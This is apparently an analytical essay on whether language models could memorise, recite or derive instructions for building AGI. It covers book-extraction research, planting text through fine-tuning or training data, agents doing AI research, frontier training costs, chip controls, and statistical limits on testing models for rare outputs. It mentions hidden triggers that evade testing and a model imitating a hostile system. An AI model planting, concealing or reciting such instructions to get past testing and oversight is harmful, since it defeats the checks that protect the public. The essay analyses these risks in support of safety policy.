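Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, which had memorised a few books almost entirely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel's first chapter, and always choosing the most probable next token, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. The novel is about 77,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens, which is longer than nanochat's code. So a widely available model has already output a text as long as a recipe for AGI might be, even though nobody intended it to memorise that text.

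How much of a book a model recalls depends heavily on the book and on the model's size. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. All three had memorised far more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. Larger models generally recalled more, but even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, recalled only a little of *Orlando*.

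Exact matching misses some of this recall. In one passage from the same comparison, the reference copy of the book contained a typo, and the model's closest output corrected it. The model had zero probability of reproducing the passage exactly, but an 86 per cent probability of coming within five edits of it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) likewise argues that requiring an exact match is too strict over tens of thousands of tokens, because long reproductions tend to be nearly exact.

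Short matches have the opposite problem, since a model can guess a short passage correctly without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared passages a model had seen in training with similar ones it could not have seen. When OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, had to continue Wikipedia articles for ten tokens, it reproduced unseen passages about a quarter as often as seen ones. Morris and colleagues go further, arguing that getting a model to output a text doesn't prove that the model stored it, because the right prompt can make a model output almost any string. Cooper and colleagues answer that the comparison with unseen text solves this problem, because a prompting method that works equally well on unseen text gives no evidence of memorization.

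The same comparison can detect memorised text that a model would almost never output. In some cases, a 50-token passage from a book counted as memorised even though Llama 3.1 70B had a probability as low as 10^-27 of generating it. That is an average of about 29 per cent per token, which is higher than the model's average on comparable text it had never seen, but nobody could sample often enough to see the model produce such a passage in full. A model can therefore contain a text that it will not output in practice, so Cooper and colleagues insist that failure to extract a text is not evidence that the model never saw it.

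### How errors add up

If a model picks a wrong token with probability e at each step, it gets through n tokens without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^n. For an even chance of a flawless copy,

(1 − e)^n = 1/2, so e ≈ 0.693 / n

To have at least a 50% chance of repeating a 100,000-token text without a mistake, a model must keep its error rate below about 7 in a million tokens. A 1 MB recipe would have about 250,000 tokens at the same bytes per token as nanochat's code, and the limit would fall below 3 in a million. A model that makes one mistake in 10,000 tokens would produce a clean copy of the 100,000-token text only once in about 22,000 attempts.

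The formula doesn't apply to a model that always picks the most probable token. Such a model makes no chance errors, but if it ranks the correct token second somewhere, every copy will contain the same mistake. The formula also assumes that one error doesn't cause others, although each wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it. The nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* suggests that a model can recover from errors, since the output must have returned to the book's text after each one.

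A recipe can still work with a few small errors, especially if it is written in prose, which tolerates them better than code does. At one error per 10,000 tokens, a 100,000-token copy would contain about ten. Random errors fall in different places in different copies, so a reader could find many of them by comparing several copies. Comparison wouldn't reveal an error in the stored text itself, because it would appear in every copy.

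### How a text gets into the weights

A model doesn't store most of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 TB of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 GB, roughly a two-thousandth of its training text. When they trained their own models on a large enough dataset with duplicates removed, the models continued passages from it correctly no more often than passages that weren't in it.

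Models therefore memorize text mainly when it is repeated in the training data. A famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations, which may be why *The Great Gatsby* is so much better preserved than *Orlando*. Other training text takes up some of the same space. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much worthless text, the models stored 20 times less about people whose facts appeared 100 times, but only 1.3 times less about people whose facts appeared 1,000 times.

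Larger models need fewer repetitions. Nguyen and colleagues found that memorising random sequences makes a model faster at memorising new ones, and their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised a few sequences after seeing them once. But each sequence was only 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, and training on new sequences made the models forget the old ones. A single copy of a long document, seen early in training, therefore seems unlikely to survive intact.

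People don't always know what is in the text they collect for training, so a company's private research notes or training code could end up there by accident, through a leak, a misconfigured website or a batch of customer conversations. A model would probably retain only traces of a file that appeared once. If thousands of people had copied the file into their own projects, the model could memorize it, much as some models have memorized *Harry Potter*. Someone with access to the training data could also add a text deliberately.

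Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is a more direct way to make it store a text. A developer can do this cheaply with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. Tan and colleagues found that such adapters store between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter in a small model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, an adapter with 1.15 million parameters stored 2.3 million bits of random data, or about 290 KB, and the total was still rising. That adapter adds less than 0.1% to the model's size. The code of nanochat is 334 KB, but it is far from random and so can be compressed, which means it would probably fit.

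Like Block's machine, the underlying model doesn't need intelligence or understanding to recite text. Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a network whose weights were random numbers. Once they added one number to adjust the scale of the network's outputs, most of these adapters stored slightly more than the same adapters did on a trained model.

However, the type of fine-tuning matters a lot. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training examples and compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers, stored 92 per cent of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. A form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, stored none of the bits because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so earned little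 or no reward. Reinforcement learning could make a model more likely to repeat a recipe it already produces occasionally, but it is a very poor way to insert one the model never produces.

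## Who would write the instructions: stored text and text the model works out

A developer can train almost any current model to recite a megabyte of text, but must have the text first. As far as the public record shows, nobody has a recipe for AGI. For now, a hardcoded recipe can contain only what people have already written, so its danger depends on how much they have written. A recipe the model works out itself doesn't have this limit, because the model could arrive at ideas nobody has had.

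### What an author could put in

The instructions would need an author, because chance is extremely unlikely to produce them. Even if Carmack's missing insights could be compressed to 8,000 bits and 10^1000 different versions of them would work, someone generating plausible English at random would produce one with a probability of only about 10^-1400.

An author could also write down a working recipe as an educated guess, without knowing that it works. Researchers publish many proposals for more capable systems but test few of them at the scale of the largest models. If one of these proposals happens to be right, a model that memorised it could recite at least part of a recipe today. But nobody could tell which proposal was the right one, so a reader who got it from a model would be no better off than one who found it in a library.

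The text that would add most to public knowledge is probably inside the leading AI companies, which keep many of their methods secret. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study of how fast Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is improving its AI. Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it did so because the material was commercially sensitive and publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

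Such a roadmap would help a competitor catch up with Anthropic, but it wouldn't explain how to build an AGI unless Anthropic already knew how. So if a company's methods leaked into training data, they could give a model at most the current state of the art.

This limit could disappear quickly, because only one person or system needs to find a recipe. After that, anyone with a copy can train it into a small model.

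### Facts scattered through the training data

A model might also assemble instructions from pieces that no author ever put together. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can do this with simpler material. In one experiment, they trained a model on the distances between various known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could later say that the city was Paris, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Models trained only on individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could write a definition of f. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complex patterns.

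In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a sharper limit. They taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. When a question required both facts, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they could answer if they first wrote out the intermediate step. This limit restricts many newer models much less, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

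Both experiments used facts that together determined the answer. For example, the distances left only one place where the city could be. Nobody knows whether the published literature determines how to build an AGI in the same way. If all the necessary ideas are published but scattered across fields, a model trained on all of them might combine them before any person does, and checking the training data for complete instructions wouldn't prevent this. But if an essential idea depends on an experiment nobody has run, combining published ideas can at best produce a guess.

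### A research paper from the future

A language model predicts text, so someone could give it the title of a research paper from 2050 and let it continue. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers this idea in detail, using AI safety research as its example.

A language model can be compared to a system that predicts what a camera will show. In this comparison, the camera is the process that collects text from the internet for training. Giving the model a prompt is like telling the predictor that a certain piece of text has been collected. The predictor infers what sort of world would most likely have produced that text, and uses this to predict what comes next in it. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and asks for the result a year later, the predictor has to work out what happened during the year.

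In principle, this could yield ideas that appear nowhere in the training text. However, a prompt can specify what a document looks like but not whether its contents are true. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the task of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation in the field, the model wrote that it would present a full solution, with principles and strategies for achieving it. The second response looked more like a paper that solves the problem, but it contained no solution. The researchers add that nobody could tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

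A future date creates another problem, because a model that has seen only text from the past may treat a paper dated 2050 as something written today under a false date, and most such documents are fiction. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when told to write from the future. A closely related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. This evidence is weak because the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues thought developers could probably train a model to make real predictions about the future, for instance by showing it documents in the order they were written.

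Even then, the model would have no future text to copy. To predict what researchers will have discovered by 2050, it would have to make the discoveries itself, so its ability to do research would limit how good its paper on AGI could be. Yudkowsky's textbook from a hundred years in the future would be extremely hard for a model to derive.

The model could well write a worse paper than it is capable of, so a poor paper doesn't prove that it couldn't write a better one. If no present-day author could plausibly write a recipe for AGI, a model predicting present-day authors will write something less impressive, whatever it could do under other conditions. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that AI systems may write much of future research. A model that imitates a hostile system could give the reader instructions for something other than what the title describes.

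### Research tasks with and without a score

How close a model is to working out the instructions depends largely on how much AI research it can do. Models do best when a program can score the result. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

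Some scored tasks require new methods as well. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents (models that run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves) looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which normally gives worse results than training on correct answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between the two, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents could measure the gap after every attempt, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a draft recipe for an AGI is to working.

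In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not have seen the answers. One question asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles the data it was meant for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to specialised chips and the open web to produce a paper fit for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

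They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing rented machines that kept crashing, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting the papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

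The agents had much more trouble deciding what to do. They began with ideas similar to the original authors', tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. The experiment's automated reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded to its criticism by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had made "a huge leap" in concluding from a few unsuccessful signals that no such signal could work.

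Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured the approaches they had taken themselves. But the failures don't appear to be specific to one model, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated nearly all of them when tested on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer Claude models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

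They also say they don't know how much of the work at the leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improvement on well-defined measures. If improvement on such measures is enough to reach AGI, the agents' poor judgement is less of an obstacle.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Work at AL4 rose from under 1% of the total in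 February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and no measured area had reached AL5.

The index relies on Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate work done by AI. The figure also doesn't measure how important the tasks were, so Claude's share of the ideas could be higher or lower than 26%.

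The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation.

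Even when the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention on over half of them. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division of labour, although this one reflects what researchers chose to delegate as well as what the agents could do.

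Models can speed up research considerably without being able to do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. The review also noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys, which the report had used as evidence.

For its November study of the speed of progress, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company provided over about eleven weeks. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute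 as the cause and believed that AI assistance accounted for much of the gain.

In September, by contrast, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, though this differs less from METR's finding than it seems to. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with AI probably responsible for more than half of the increase. If the overall rate doubled and AI caused just over half of the rise, AI alone would have raised the rate by a little over 50%. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave a similar figure, a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

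METR's estimate is newer and comes from outside the company, but it is far from certain. Chan and Huamani report that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. Readers also can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed. In a summary that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but thought that development could speed up further by default.

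### From doing research to writing a recipe

Models are therefore helping to build their successors, and doing more of the work than a year ago. That is still far from answering a single request with complete instructions for an AGI, which no published evidence shows a model doing.

Agents inside an AI company can run experiments on thousands of chips, read private code and ask a researcher when they get stuck. They can test each step before taking the next, which makes a long search feasible. A model that answers from a prompt alone has to predict how all those experiments would turn out, and an early wrong prediction can make every later step wrong. It could still give valuable help with parts of the job, and Anthropic placed limits on that kind of help in 2026. A model connected to enough computing power could run the experiments first and then write the recipe. A model may therefore be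 able to derive a recipe after months of supervised research even if it can't do so in a chat window.

The lack of published examples is only moderate evidence that no model can do it. Companies don't publish everything their unreleased models write, and a correct recipe might look just like the many mistaken ones that models can produce on request. Kirgis and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Their automated reviewers correctly rejected both of the agents' papers, but because both were bad, nobody could tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected good research too. The most convincing test of a recipe would be to follow it and see whether it produced an AGI.

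## What someone holding the instructions would still need

Suppose a chatbot gives someone correct instructions for building an AGI, as 1 MB of code and notes. They would have to understand the instructions well enough to spot copying errors. They would also have to get the code running, collect training data, find chips and electricity, and pay for everything. During training, they would have to watch the results and decide what to do when something went wrong.

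Someone holding the instructions would still need training data, which is easy to overlook because a recipe can describe it in a sentence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the recent gain in efficiency may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A few megabytes of instructions could explain how to filter or generate such data, but the reader would still have to do it.

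Chips matter most during training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that AI runs on) to train, but only a few to run. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

### What a frontier training run costs

Researchers measure training compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations for the largest runs of 2026.

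Developers rarely publish what a run costs, but rental prices allow an estimate. The $100 that nanochat's four-hour run costs on eight chips works out at about $3 per chip per hour. A chip of that kind, Nvidia's H100, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, then

3 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 7.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 208 million chip-hours

At $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $625 million. With 100,000 chips, it would take 87 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster would draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A company with newer chips of its own would pay less for the run, but the estimate leaves out staff, data, failed runs and earlier experiments.

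### How fast the cost falls

Better methods keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how strongly capability depends on compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Comparing Llama models of different sizes trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

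The result depends heavily on k. Two generations of Llama gave yearly factors of 4 and 5, while a third gave 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Other researchers' estimates also vary widely, from 1.1 to 300 in Epoch AI's survey. The survey's author, Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark study, guesses 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but he acknowledges that his guess could easily change.

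Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches a given capability with the least compute so far, though other models may already have that capability. Developers catching up can save a lot of compute by training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of a larger one's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on the compute needed to *run* a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and combines this with three estimates for training. His yearly factor is 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

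| Source | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 years | 3 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

These factors may not apply equally to large and small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-examined an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and added the gains other studies had measured, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more as compute grows. The main one is the transformer, which was 6 times as efficient as the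 older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues had to extend such trends by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models.

### What a hundredfold or thousandfold saving would change

Assume that known methods could produce an AGI with the compute of one current frontier run, and that a recipe reduces this compute. With the same chips and prices as before, the run would cost:

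| | Operations | Chips needed to finish in 87 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the recipe | 3 × 10^26 | 100,000 | $625 million |
| Hundredfold saving | 3 × 10^24 | 1,000 | $6.25 million |
| Thousandfold saving | 3 × 10^23 | 100 | $625,000 |

Only some governments and very large companies can spend $625 million on one attempt. Many start-ups, universities and criminal organisations could raise $6.25 million, and $625,000 is the price of a house in many cities. After a thousandfold saving, a single machine with eight chips could finish the job in about three years.

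Savings of this size have precedents, at least for weaker models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. For smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same performance. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, so good methods did more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to improve the best models.

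The example also depends on how much compute known methods would need to build an AGI, which nobody knows. If they would need a hundred times more than today's largest training runs, a hundredfold saving would only bring the cost down to $625 million. And if the recipe saves proportionally more at larger scales, a group with 100 chips would benefit less than a company with 100,000.

The advantage would also shrink with time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold a year. A hundredfold reduction in the compute needed equals about two years of that growth, so instructions found today might mainly give small groups early access to a system that large companies would soon build anyway.

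### Why a fixed plan is not enough

An author has to write the instructions before the reader begins, and can't foresee everything that will happen. In the discussion beneath *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one commenter argues that this severely limits what a plan can do in a complicated world. To write a whole programme of biological research in advance, an author would have to work out what every possible result of every experiment would mean and include a branch for each, even for results that never occur.

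The commenter compares this to a chess program that must announce all its moves before the game starts. If the opponent has three reasonable replies at each of 40 moves, the program has to prepare for 3^40 games, or about 12 billion billion. A program that waits for each reply only has to work out moves for the game it is playing. The commenter calls reasoners "a way of compressing plans", since a short instruction to look at the results and think about them replaces an enormous tree of instructions. Someone who asks for a complete plan in such a domain can at best get a plan to run a reasoner and let it adapt.

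Another reader was more optimistic about written advice, and suggested that a few pages of English might give a beginner better than even odds of beating a particular expert at least once, by exploiting habits in the expert's play. A different reader was sure that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would easily beat a beginner who had even a perfect book, because the beginner would still calculate more slowly and blunder more often. Memorising a line of moves doesn't help much. If each of Carlsen's replies is 98% predictable, he will follow a 40-move line to the end only 45% of the time. The most hopeful suggestion was that the ideal book would teach new concepts instead of moves, so that the beginner could judge unfamiliar positions.

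Training a model has fewer surprises than a game against Carlsen, because there is no opponent, computers repeat instructions reliably, and a recipe could list the common faults and their remedies. Unlike most plans, a recipe for AGI needs to cover only the steps until the system works, because the system can reason and adapt from then on. The commenter considered this possibility too, but doubted that a question-answering system would be the first to design a working mind. That is a reason to doubt that such a system could derive a recipe, but it doesn't make an existing recipe harder to follow.

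A reader would still have to find out whether the recipe works, and small trials may not settle this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If a recipe's benefits appear only at scale, the first real test could cost as much as the whole project. If that test fails, a rough outline and an assistant who can work out why may be more useful than a detailed plan with nobody to adjust it.

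### Skill that is hard to write down

Written instructions leave out experts' tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice or from one another and can't fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with weapons designers to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement, for example about how far to trust a computer simulation. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of this judgement would be lost, and later generations would have to partly reinvent the weapons even if they had the documents.

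The history of the Soviet bomb gives some support to this view. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its close copy until August 1949. Much of the delay came from having to produce the plutonium, so missing tacit knowledge can't account for all four years. Still, someone with a good description can have most of the work left to do.

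*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models can make up for missing laboratory skill. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

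The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they got stuck. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

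Tacit knowledge explains only part of the trial's results. Both groups did better than expected at growing cells, which the researchers had thought would be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Assembling DNA went badly, partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Bad information, as well as a lack of manual skill, therefore held back some participants with models. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what is hard to describe in text.

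AI research needs much less manual skill than laboratory biology. Code specifies every step exactly, and when a run fails, an assistant can read the error messages, change the program and try again. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for their two papers. A reader who can't program might therefore get much further with a recipe for AGI than a novice biologist gets with a laboratory protocol.

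How much an assistant helps depends on which tasks it can't do. Tadepalli criticises economic models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, unlimited numbers of AI assistants can multiply the output of a human team by at most

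(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of research tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With his central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. If tasks can't make up for one another at all, the limits fall to 2 and 10. The model also ignores shortages of chips for experiments, which an assistant can't fix by being clever.

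Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were weakest at choosing which ideas to pursue. Good instructions already include most of those choices, so someone following them needs an assistant mainly for the engineering that current agents do well. For AI, tacit knowledge therefore looks like a weaker barrier than chips and money.

### Controlling chips, research or both

Some people conclude that governments should control chips, because they cannot control text. A recipe is easy to copy, fits in a small model, and can't be recalled once it has spread. Chips are physical objects, and a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. Barnett describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. These controls would work whether a recipe had leaked, been hardcoded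 into a model or been derived by one. Compute has been found to explain most of the difference between leading models, and there is evidence that the two most important improvements in methods help less at small scale. Both findings also support controlling chips.

Barnett himself thinks chip controls would not be enough for long. Suppose governments leave training runs below 10^24 operations unmonitored, and a dangerous model currently takes 3 × 10^26. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, then after a little over three years someone could train that model below the limit. The wait would be about six years at Tadepalli's rate and about seventeen months at MIRI's. If somebody published a recipe that cut the compute needed a hundredfold, these periods would shrink to about seven months, fourteen months and three months respectively. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then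 have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Smuggling and methods for spreading one training run across many small sites would make this harder.

The argument for restricting research as well as chips is that a chip limit works only while methods improve slowly. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100 chips. Much of this research could therefore have continued under a strict chip limit. But he counted every improvement equally, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to two changes. Restricting research might be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, and governments could track and interview them.

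Limits on publication would be easier to introduce than limits on research. They would stop companies and universities from sharing their methods with everyone, and the large differences in efficiency between developers suggest that some methods stay private for a while. But they wouldn't stop a rival from making the same discovery, and they would deprive outside researchers of work they could check or use to make models safer. Limits on research would go further, but Barnett concedes that they would be hard to verify, especially if states refused to open secret programmes to inspectors. They would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

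Chip controls have the stronger case as a first step, because they hinder even someone who already has the instructions. Restrictions on research and publication can only delay the development or spread of instructions, but that delay matters because sufficiently efficient instructions would need so few chips that controls could not keep people from getting enough.

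## Testing a model and inspecting its weights

A single reply containing instructions for building an AGI proves that a model can output them, but a million replies without them are much weaker evidence that it can't.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a recipe turns up in a fraction p of replies. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident about an upper limit on p, a tester looks for the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

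(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if something never happens in n random tests, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If a model never outputs instructions for building an AGI in a million random tests, the rate is therefore below about 3 in a million. At a billion replies a day, it could still output them up to 3,000 times a day. To lower that limit to once a day, testers would need three billion tests with no such output, and they would need a way to check every reply.

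The rule also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts people will send. If they aren't, the limit doesn't hold, and it offers no protection against someone who knows a trigger.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Researchers can use less compute to estimate how often a very rare output occurs by making it happen more often and then correcting for the increase. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on three tiny transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code, and always took the highest-scoring token as the output. For each kind of input, they picked 256 tokens that a model outputs on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They had measured the true rates by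 running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then used each method to estimate those rates from about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the rare output, instead of from the ordinary distribution p. For a model M and a target token t, it relies on the identity

Pr(M(x) = t) = average, over inputs x drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if M(x) = t, otherwise 0]

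If the search makes an input 1,000 times as likely as usual, each appearance of that input counts one-thousandth as much. The estimate is correct on average, but the search has to find some inputs that produce the token.

The other family of methods works with *activations*, the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way from input to output, and doesn't need to find an input that produces the target token. One method records the activations for many ordinary inputs, splits each list into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true.

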